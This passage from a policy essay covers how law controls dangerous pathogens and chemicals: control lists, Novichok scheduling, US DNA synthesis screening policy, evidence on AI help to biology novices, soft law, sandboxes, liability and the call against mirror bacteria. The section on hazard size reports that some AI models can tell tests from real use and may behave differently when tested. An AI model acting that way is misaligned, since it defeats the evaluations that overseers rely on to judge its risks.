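A control list names substances or organisms that the law restricts. The US government keeps one for "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that it considers severe threats to health or farming. Anyone possessing, using or transferring a select agent needs the government's permission. The Commerce Control List identifies goods, including some pathogens and toxins, that may require an export licence.

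Officials like control lists because they are easy to apply. A laboratory manager can look up a name in a minute, and a court can tell whether a defendant held something forbidden. But somebody has to add each entry, which can take years. SARS killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, but the United States did not make the virus a select agent until 2012. A molecule that nobody has made before won't be listed by name, however toxic it is. Researchers have shown that AI tools can propose toxic molecules, including some that appear on no control list.

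Lawmakers can try to cover agents they haven't named by defining a named agent to include anything similar enough to it. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to produce smallpox virus without permission, and defined the virus to include anything with more than 85% of its gene sequence. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) explain in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that this definition arguably covered vaccinia, the much milder virus in the smallpox vaccine. In 2006 the government's biosecurity advisers called for the law's repeal. A higher threshold would have excluded vaccinia but might also have excluded a dangerous relative of smallpox, because genetic similarity is only a rough guide to what a virus does.

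Regulators can also define what they restrict by its effects. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed restrictions on American investment in certain foreign biotechnology. According to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*, they would cover work on export-controlled agents and on "novel agents and toxins capable of similar effects". This wording should go out of date more slowly than a list of names. But an investor or judge has to know what a new agent does to tell whether the rule applies, and nobody can test its effects on people.

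### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, prohibits any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the treaty's lists. The three lists, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and what international inspectors may routinely check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, such as sarin. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, such as phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics and armies used as a weapon in the First World War.

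Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first agreed to add chemicals to its schedules on November 27, 2019, more than 22 years after the treaty took effect. The additions were mainly Novichoks, nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Governments had long known about them. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, described the programme publicly in 1992, before the treaty opened for signature. One reason governments kept quiet was that listing a weapon also publicizes it. According to a leaked cable, the US State Department told its diplomats in 2009 to avoid discussing Novichoks.

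In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands then proposed adding two families of the compounds to Schedule 1, and Russia made its own proposal. Members adopted versions of both proposals 20 months after the attack, and the changes took effect in June 2020. That was quick for a treaty with more than 190 members, and faster than EPA's rule on methylene chloride. Nearly all of the delay came before the attack, when governments had the information but no pressing reason to act.

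The additions listed whole families of compounds, as some countries do with illegal drugs, but still left gaps. In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The treaty's inspectors found a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the schedules.

The poisoning was still illegal under the broader ban. The gap was in detection, because governments do not have to declare stocks of an unlisted compound and inspectors have no routine reason to look for one. AI could widen this gap by adding more unlisted poisons, though many already exist.

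### Viruses that were on nobody's list

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. The viruses do not infect people, but they raise the question of which rules apply to an organism that had never existed before.

Few rules applied to the viruses. No one was selling them, so FDA and EPA had nothing to review. They were not select agents and did not descend from any. The main rules that applied were the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on synthetic DNA, under which a committee at the researchers' own institution reviews how they will contain the work. The team had also chosen to keep viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the AI's training data, though no law required it.

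Such light oversight was reasonable for viruses that attack only bacteria. If the new organism had been dangerous to people, a good committee might have noticed. But NIH's guidelines bind only institutions that receive its funding, and a private laboratory may have no such committee. Any check from outside the laboratory would have depended largely on the company that supplied the DNA.

### From honour system to official guidance

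Biologists who need a long stretch of DNA usually send the sequence to a company, which makes the molecule for them. In gene synthesis screening, the company compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, staff ask what the DNA is for and may refuse the order. Biosecurity specialists value this step because a design on a computer has to be made into a physical molecule before it can hurt anyone.

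Companies began screening on their own initiative. In 2002 scientists in New York State announced that they had made poliovirus from its published sequence and purchased DNA, without a sample of the virus. Soon afterwards the American company Blue Heron Biotech began testing software that compared orders with the genomes of select agents. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company and had a short fragment of smallpox DNA, chosen to be harmless, delivered to a house in London. Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium that summer, but it relied on volunteers and faded away.

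A more durable group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, started in November 2009. Its members agreed to screen every order, have an expert examine suspicious matches and keep records for eight years. Epstein and colleagues recount a "standards war" earlier that year, when two of the largest manufacturers proposed a fully automatic check against a fixed list, which they dropped after criticism. The check would have been faster and cheaper than expert review but less thorough. Careful screening took up a growing share of the revenue from each order, because the price of DNA was falling while the cost of experts' time was not.

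Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes the same pressure from inside a company that sells synthetic DNA. Screening delays orders and sometimes means refusing a sale, which a less careful competitor may then make. This is why the companies, unusually, have asked for regulation.

In 2010, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued voluntary guidance for gene synthesis suppliers. Officials had chosen guidance over legislation partly because they expected it to be easier to update. The guidance advised suppliers to look for sequences whose closest match was an organism on the select agent list or, for foreign orders, the Commerce Control List. Some commenters wanted suppliers to look beyond the lists, but HHS declined because nobody could reliably work out from a sequence alone whether an unlisted organism was dangerous. Epstein and colleagues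 also point out that going beyond the lists would have meant restricting the DNA of organisms that people could lawfully acquire whole.

HHS promised to review the guidance regularly. The government did not begin a serious review until 2018, let it lapse, started again in 2020 and published the revision in 2023. Although the guidance was flexible, it took 13 years to change, longer than EPA's methylene chloride rule took to go from the start of the evaluation to defeat in court. The people responsible had other things to do, and no deadline made them return to the review. Ossification can't explain the delay, since companies had little reason to sue over nonbinding guidance.

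### A condition of federal money

In April 2024 the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the two stages of this requirement. From April 26, 2025, federally funded life-science researchers were to buy only from suppliers that checked customers and screened sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) against the US lists. From October 13, 2026, suppliers were to screen pieces as short as 50 nucleotides and look for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even those from unlisted organisms.

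On May 5, 2025, when the first stage had barely begun, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement came 15 months late. Meanwhile, even specialists disagreed about what the rules were. Epstein and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the order had revoked the funding requirement. In October, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) still warned suppliers that the second stage would begin on the 13th and that the government had not issued the guidance they needed to comply.

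By then, AI had given them a practical reason to look beyond resemblance. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that screening software had missed some AI-designed protein sequences, and the software's makers updated it. This good outcome depended on researchers finding the weakness first and on companies choosing to install the update.

The White House issued the new policy on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, sets out its main requirements:

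- Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must check their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- New benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
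- An institution can lose its funding at once, and be ineligible for more for up to five years, because of one researcher's violation.

NIST will also maintain the list of worrying sequences and test suppliers by trying to get past their checks. Under the earlier framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. In December 2006, the government's biosecurity advisers recommended tying research money to the use of compliant suppliers. The new policy will not take full effect until October 2027, almost 21 years later, even though hardly anyone in the field opposed screening in principle during that time.

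*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the policy, reports the reactions of American biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but worried about pieces below the 50-nucleotide threshold. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed to the many benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but doesn't require it.

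The larger gap is private research. *A risk-based framework* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A later president could also withdraw the policy, as Trump did with Biden's.

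### Congress and the AI executives

Only legislation can cover the whole American market. On January 29, 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would also set up a place at NIST to test new biosecurity tools and require the government to look for gaps in its existing powers.

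On June 3 an open letter urged Congress to act before the session ended. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, along with biologists and former White House officials. In the letter, reprinted in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), they ask for mandatory record-keeping as well as screening, so that investigators could trace a dangerous sequence that slipped through.

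AI companies give up very little by supporting this, since DNA suppliers bear most of the cost. Large suppliers may gain if smaller rivals struggle to comply. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that regulation could entrench the biggest companies, and suggest clear public standards and independent screening services to keep costs down for smaller ones. These interests don't make the argument for screening wrong. The letter is also careful about AI. It calls the evidence on present dangers "genuinely mixed" and bases its case on concerns that are decades older.

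A second bill, H.R. 10197, followed in the House on August 31. Neither has become law, and both will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to combine them early in the next Congress and require binding rules within a year of enactment. On that timetable, the first rules for private customers would probably arrive in 2028.

### Other countries

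Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have chosen different approaches, and none of the three has a binding requirement in force.

| Place | Measure | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive policy of November 2026 | Federally funded life scientists and their suppliers | Issued; full force in October 2027 |
| United States | Senate and House bills | Suppliers, including those with private customers | Pending in committee |
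| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Suppliers and users | Published, but voluntary |
| European Union | European Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Still a proposal; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers, with details left to a regulator | Stalled in parliament |

The European proposal has the strongest penalties, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk. New Zealand's screening provisions are stuck because they are part of a bill that would also change the rules on genetically modified organisms, which is far more controversial.

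Europe has also paired screening with looser product review, but in separate laws that are moving at different speeds. The Biotech Act is a regulation with a companion directive, and the directive would create a faster route to market for some genetically modified microbes. National governments agreed their position on the directive in June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul*. In November the European Parliament voted to relax the rules on releasing such microbes, despite objections from campaigners, which Save Our Seeds' *GM microbes* (2026) sets out. The regulation, which contains the screening requirement, was still an early-stage proposal when OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reported an Austrian parliamentary debate on it in October.

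A customer refused in one country can try a supplier in another. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which publicly show that they screen. ChinaTalk puts China's share of suppliers at about 34%. China has no national screening policy, though some of its biggest suppliers, including BGI, belong to the international consortium and say they follow its rules.

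American rules can reach some of these companies indirectly. US customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers that want their business would have to comply. Mehta and Hopkins think this could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. The total danger would fall by less than half, because somebody planning harm would look for a supplier that the rules don't reach.

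According to Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, would count it as success if by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers screened orders and 90% spotted dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and each of those caught nine in ten dangerous orders, a dangerous order to a randomly chosen supplier would fail 72% of the time. This would be a large improvement on no screening, but a determined buyer might try another supplier, so it matters a great deal whether the first one reports the attempt. Under the new American policy, the FBI and other authorities would hear about flagged orders directly.

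### How large the hazard is

The value of these controls depends on how many people would try to build a biological weapon and how many of them could succeed. They would need more than DNA. Critics of the more alarming forecasts have long argued that tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn in the laboratory and can't easily write down, is a bigger obstacle than getting DNA. AI might reduce that obstacle by answering a beginner's questions as they come up.

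*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, so there was no significant benefit from AI.

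This is better evidence than a written test because the participants had to do the physical work themselves. But it doesn't rule out a modest effect. The percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, and a trial of this size would most likely have found no significant difference even if AI had doubled the success rate. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

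Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Lack of practical skill was therefore not the only thing holding the novices back. This makes the result less reassuring about later models, because AI developers are good at improving a model's advice but not its users' manual skill.

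Developers' own assessments have become more cautious since the trial. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers help with known types of weapons. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

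A model can reach a threshold in this sense without anyone having shown that it can produce a weapon, because a company may apply the stricter safeguards once it can no longer rule the danger out. Several developers did this in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Extra safeguards cost money and annoy customers, so a developer that says its product may be dangerous is fairly credible. Outside checking is more important when a developer says its product is below a threshold.

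The same report warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave after release. A model may score well on written questions about laboratory work and still be little help to someone whose experiment has failed for an unknown reason. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

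Laboratory trials avoid some of these problems but take much longer. Hong and colleagues finished their experiments in August 2025 and published six months later. By December 2026 the models they had tested were well over a year old, and no trial of comparable size had measured how much newer models could help a beginner.

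## Rules built to be revised: planned adaptation, soft law, sandboxes and liability

Rules that rest on trials of AI models can go out of date as quickly as the trials do. Some reformers therefore want officials to write rules with the expectation of revising them. Others would rely less on binding rules and more on voluntary standards or lawsuits. Many scientists want their colleagues to stop working toward bacteria built from mirror-image molecules before anyone can make them.

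### Scheduled reviews

In planned adaptation, officials issue a rule and commit to reviewing it, usually on a set date. In the meantime, they fund research on the questions they were least sure about. At the review, scientists summarise the new evidence and officials decide whether to tighten, loosen or keep the rule. This can shorten the time between a discovery and a revised rule, but it does not speed up the first rule.

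McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched the US government for examples of planned adaptation, mostly in health, safety and the environment. They collected 32 initiatives that supposedly reviewed existing rules. In more than half, the review had not happened or had dealt only with paperwork. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had kept them.

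Only five of the 32 programmes on the original list both gathered new evidence and used it to reconsider old decisions. Reviews under TSCA were not among the five. Some agencies had changed rules without gathering evidence, and others had gathered it but left their rules as they were. The federal auto-safety agency published a series of studies on how well its rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used one to adjust a rule.

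| Programme | What starts a review | Who weighs the evidence | Record by 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution limits | A five-year timetable | EPA's research staff and outside scientists | Many limits changed, but reviews ran late |
| Air safety | An accident or near miss | The National Transportation Safety Board | Authorities adopted over 80% of its recommendations for all kinds of transport |
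| Medicines | Reports of side effects after approval | FDA | Weak, because doctors had little reason to report |
| Human nutrition | Money for a new study | A panel of the National Academies | About every five years at first, then irregular |
| Animal nutrition | Money for a new study | A panel of the National Academies | Repeated updates, then irregular as funding fell |

The air pollution programme is the most complete. Congress added the five-year reviews to the Clean Air Act in 1977. EPA's research staff summarise what scientists know about a pollutant, outside specialists check the summary, and other officials then advise the head of EPA on whether to change the limit. For airborne particles, Congress also paid for ten years of research on the questions the next reviews would have to answer. EPA at first limited the total amount of particles in the air. When studies linked illness most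 strongly to smaller particles, it instead limited those under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5.

McCray and colleagues cite estimates that the Clean Air Act accounts for about three-quarters of the measured benefits of federal regulation, and that reducing particle pollution accounts for 90% of the Act's share. If both estimates are right, controlling particles produces about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation. EPA would have limited particles even without scheduled reviews, so the reviews aren't responsible for all of these benefits. But because the benefits are so large, even a modest improvement to the rule is worth a lot.

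EPA often missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after opponents sued. A timetable written into law doesn't guarantee a prompt review, as the overdue reviews of old pesticides also show.

No agency in the survey had pushed enthusiastically for planned adaptation, and Congress usually imposed it. Officials worried that changing course would make them look weak, and that companies would resist complying with a rule that might soon disappear. Some said they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone revisit old ones. McCray and colleagues suspect that companies often prefer a poor but stable rule to a changing one, and that campaigners fear companies would outspend them each time an agency reopened a rule.

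They answer that agencies could save planned adaptation for cases where the facts are very uncertain or the stakes are high. They add that researchers and funders have little reason to study a question that officials regard as closed, and that a coming review gives them one. For contested chemicals, though, more frequent reviews would give opponents more opportunities to go to court, because every revision would be a new rule they could challenge, as they did with methylene chloride.

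### Rules that expire and approvals that change

A sunset clause makes a rule or a legal power expire on a set date unless somebody renews it. It is meant to get rid of obsolete rules that nobody finds time to repeal. It has worked fairly well for the fees that drug companies pay FDA. Congress has renewed them every five years since 1992, and each renewal is a chance to adjust FDA's timetables. FDA needs the money and the companies want quick reviews, so both want a deal.

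Congress may let a useful rule lapse because it is busy or because a few members object. US rules that made high-risk chemical plants guard against terrorism lapsed this way on July 28, 2023, and EPA's fees for chemical reviews could soon do the same. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by choosing carefully what expires. If an exemption from review expires, the companies that benefit from it have to argue for its renewal, whereas a safety rule that expires has to be defended by the people it protects, who may be less organised.

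An approval can also authorise specified changes in advance. A US law of December 2022 lets the maker of a medical device include a plan for later changes in its application to FDA. The maker describes the changes, how it will test each one, and what results would count as a pass. If FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without filing again. This avoids repeated reviews of small improvements, such as updates to software that reads medical scans. Changes the maker did not foresee still go through ordinary review.

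A similar plan might suit engineered microbes in closed tanks, where a company may want to alter a familiar strain many times. It would be riskier for microbes released outdoors, where an altered strain may not behave as it did in the laboratory.

*Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes "adaptive licensing" for medicines. The regulator approves a drug earlier than usual, but only for patients whose likely benefit justifies the risk. Doctors record how those patients do, and the regulator uses the results to widen, narrow or revise the licence. Adaptive licensing is just a weaker review if nobody collects good data after approval.

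McCray and colleagues explain why good data can't be taken for granted. To report a side effect, a busy doctor has to suspect the drug, doubt their own choice of treatment and fill in a form. In 2006, after the painkiller Vioxx turned out to have serious side effects, the Institute of Medicine proposed that the FDA review everything known about each new drug after five years on the market. It also proposed a government-industry partnership to find money for the necessary studies.

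### Soft law

Soft law, which Marchant favours, consists of standards, codes and guidelines that governments can't directly enforce. A professional society, a group of companies or an agency can draft a standard, consult the people it affects and publish it without formal rulemaking, then revise it in the same way. Soft law mainly addresses slow legislation and rulemaking.

Marchant recalls that around 2006 some experts insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specifically on nanotechnology. He adds that soft law can cross borders and that a standard that doesn't work is easy to drop. But soft law isn't always quick to change. The US government took 13 years to revise its voluntary guidance on gene synthesis screening.

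Critics of soft law usually complain that nobody enforces it. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a colleague at Arizona State University, collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI, and about two-thirds had no public mechanism for enforcing their commitments. Marchant replies that others can enforce them. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that ignores an accepted standard, and a court can hold the company liable for the resulting damage. He concedes that companies are harder to persuade when a guideline would cut their profits.

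His example from biology is stem-cell research. The leading journals accept papers only from scientists who show that they followed agreed standards, and scientists need publications to advance their careers. In 2016 the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research called for a prohibition, for the time being, on any attempt to produce children from gene-edited embryos. Two years later He Jiankui, a scientist in China, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Journals could refuse his paper, but only after he had done the experiment. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years for practising medicine illegally.

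So the journals' rule probably influences the many scientists who want a respectable career, but it did not stop one who was willing to break with his field. Such a rule may be good enough for most stem-cell research, but it would not be for work on an organism that could spread.

Soft law also tends to accumulate as different groups issue codes that overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. In 2015 Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed a coordinating committee for each emerging technology, with members from government, industry, universities and public-interest groups. The committee would track existing laws and codes, look for gaps and conflicts, and suggest who should deal with them, but it would not make or enforce rules.

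Companies and agencies could ignore such a committee, and people might question who chose its members, but it could start work without waiting for a legislature to act. The idea remains largely untested. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) includes part of it, a group of agencies that the White House science office is to convene to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. That group would help officials keep up, but it has no seats for industry or the public.

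### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator and firms test a product or a rule under limited conditions. The regulator picks a few companies, learns how they make the product, works out which rules apply and what evidence it needs, and publishes guidance for everyone else. This can shorten premarket review when the delay comes from officials not knowing what to ask for and applicants not knowing what to send.

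The British government pays for such trials through its Engineering Biology Sandbox Fund. In October 2024 it awarded £1.6 million for work on cell-cultivated products, foods such as meat and fish grown from animal cells. The Food Standards Agency and its Scottish counterpart run the programme. Food Safety Magazine lists eight participating companies, three British and the others from France, the Netherlands, Australia and the United States.

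The Food Standards Agency describes its "sandbox" as a forum in which companies and academics discuss the details of production under the agency's supervision. Companies that take part still need the usual approval before they can sell their products.

Vincent (2026), in *Regulatory Sandbox for Cell-Cultivated Products (CCPs)*, reported to the agency's business committee on the programme's first year. The average time officials took to send an applicant a first request for more information fell from 195 days before the programme began in March 2025 to 90 days afterwards. These averages cover only four applications before the programme and three since, and the agency had also assigned dedicated staff to this work, which may explain much of the improvement.

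The agency's target for a routine application is about two and a half years. Saving 105 days at one step would cut that by about 11%, if no other step took longer as a result. By March 2026 two applications had reached formal risk assessment, and the agency expected to complete both before the programme ends in February 2027. The timing depends partly on how quickly the applicants fill gaps in their data.

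Companies seem to like the programme. Between two surveys, the number that said they were confident about applying in Britain rose from seven to 13, and the number that said they knew what data to include rose from six to 11. Seven companies had used an advice service for applicants, and one had then applied. The agency published three guidance documents in 2025, and Protein Production Technology's *FSA publishes new guidance to help cell-cultivated food companies* (2026) reports another four in July 2026.

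An agency that spends two years helping companies and measures its success partly by their confidence may find it harder to turn them down. One investor told officials that a company's place in the sandbox was an important reason for investing in it. In the agency's favour, an independent committee of scientists examines the applications, the guidance is public, and companies outside the programme can use the advice service. The agency's independence will be easier to judge when it has to decide on a participant's product that has weak evidence behind it.

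Britain and the European Union are also negotiating a common agreement on food and farm products, which could supersede this work by bringing British approvals closer to European ones. Vincent argues that British officials will need what they have learned whatever the result.

This kind of trial suits a food that stays in a factory until officials approve it. They could not learn about a contagious organism by letting a few companies release it.

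### Liability and insurance

Dickinson would rely mainly on liability, which can make those who cause harm pay for it without a new rule. People injured by a laboratory's carelessness can sue it, and the prospect of paying damages gives the laboratory a reason to be careful. Insurers add to the pressure by charging risky customers more or making safety measures a condition of cover.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, published on October 2, 2026, Daniel Irowa-Omoregie and Jake Jordan discuss why responsibility is harder to assign in biology. One company may supply an AI model, another the biological material, and a third may run the experiment. The developer knows what the model can do, the researcher knows the project's purpose, and the laboratory controls the work. After an accident, a court would have to decide which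 of them could best have prevented it, even though none of them had all the relevant information.

Irowa-Omoregie and Jordan also contrast contamination that temporarily closes a laboratory with an infection that escapes from it. The infection can keep causing harm in other countries without any further act by the laboratory, and it may be unclear which country's courts should hear the case or whose insurance should pay.

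The gas leak at Bhopal raised some of these problems even though the poison stayed in one city. A subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide ran the plant. Victims sued Union Carbide in the United States, but judges there sent the case to India. The company settled in 1989 for $470 million, a small sum for each victim because the leak had killed thousands of people and injured hundreds of thousands.

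Liability gives too little incentive to prevent accidents that could do more damage than anyone can pay for. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of releasing a pathogen that would do $10 billion of damage. A better ventilation system would cost $1 million a year and halve that chance. The table shows how much the system would save the laboratory or its insurer in expected payments.

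| Most that victims could collect | Expected payment a year | Saved by halving the chance |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million, the laboratory's own assets | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $500,000 |
| $2 billion | $2 million | $1 million |
| $10 billion, the full damage | $10 million | $5 million |

The system prevents $5 million of expected damage a year and costs $1 million, so it is worthwhile for society. But a laboratory that can lose only its own $50 million has no financial reason to buy it, because the system would reduce the laboratory's expected losses by only $25,000 a year. Even compulsory insurance of $1 billion would not make the purchase worthwhile for the laboratory. Its owners might install the system out of conscience or fear for their reputation, but liability alone would not persuade them.

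One reply is to make everyone who creates the risk share the cost. American nuclear operators, for instance, must buy insurance and, if any operator's plant has a serious accident, contribute to a common fund. But the law caps their total liability, so the public could still bear part of the cost of the worst accidents. Insurers also need to estimate how likely an accident is, and there is no record of engineered pandemics from which to calculate a premium.

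Liability is therefore much more useful for worker injuries, contaminated products and local leaks than for pandemics. It is no use against someone who deliberately releases a pathogen and doesn't expect to be caught, though it may encourage that person's suppliers to check their customers.

### The call not to make mirror bacteria

Marchant noted in 2011 that society could also narrow the gap by slowing the science. Scientists have been trying to stop one dangerous project, mirror life, before it succeeds.

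Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things mostly use only one. Their DNA is right-handed, and their proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. Chemists can make the opposite versions, which the body breaks down more slowly. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* gives the example of etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients that consists almost entirely of right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of reversed molecules.

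In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium might be impossible to control. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules and might not respond to reversed ones. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might not attack it, and many antibiotics might fail. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the group included two Nobel laureates and several researchers who had led efforts to make mirror cells, some of them with a US government grant from 2019. The group concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence of safety.

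Some scientists think the danger of mirror life is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria, and thinks chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin argues in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would compete poorly with ordinary bacteria.

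Researchers can test part of this disagreement safely by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules without making a mirror bacterium. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but that the evidence on immunity is less certain. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, is offering grants for such experiments.

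The case for holding off on making mirror bacteria is unusually strong even if Perrin and Ellington turn out to be right. Mirror molecules have medical uses, but a mirror bacterium has few known uses, so a ban on making one would sacrifice little. Estimates of the time needed to make one range from 10 to 30 years, and nobody is known to be trying. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) argues that governments can't rely on dealing with harms as they appear, because knowledge of how to make the organism could spread quickly once somebody succeeded.

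The call had gained considerable official support by the end of 2026. Participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference named after the 1975 Asilomar meeting signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium as a precaution. In its brief *Mirror Life*, published on March 9, 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board asked governments to agree on "red lines" well before anyone can make such an organism.

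The United States went furthest on July 20, 2026, when it classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research (work that makes a biological agent more harmful) and barred federal funding for it. An institution that breaks the policy can lose its life-science funding for up to five years. The policy defines dangerous research by its likely results instead of by a list of organisms, and officials must review the policy at least every four years. It generally does not cover design work done on computers, and it states that stopping privately funded work would take a new law.

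The same policy covers much research on ordinary pathogens, and that part is more contentious. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts fear the policy will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Mirror bacteria do not yet exist, so doctors do not need to prepare for them in the same way.

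No treaty or other binding global rule prohibits mirror life. Supporters of the call argue in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint is not enough and that governments must turn it into lasting policy. If the necessary tools became widely available, a voluntary promise would not stop someone who wanted to do harm. The tools are improving. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota built an ordinary, non-mirror cell from non-living parts, and the cell could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has warned that a sufficiently powerful AI model could greatly shorten the time it takes to make a mirror bacterium.

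Scientists also disagree about how early to stop research that could lead to a mirror bacterium. A mirror ribosome, a reversed copy of the structure that builds a cell's proteins, would help chemists make useful mirror proteins but would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that studies mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the line should not be drawn just before the final step, because even a small violation would then be dangerous. The science-policy adviser Gérard Escher favours a few clear, narrow limits over a sweeping global framework, according to GESDA's account of a panel in Geneva, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

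A limit on mirror DNA might satisfy both men. Governments could let companies sell mirror DNA containing a few genes while banning pieces that resemble a whole genome or a large part of one. Suppliers could check the length and content of an order without judging the customer's intentions.

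## Faster testing and rules for whole classes of substances

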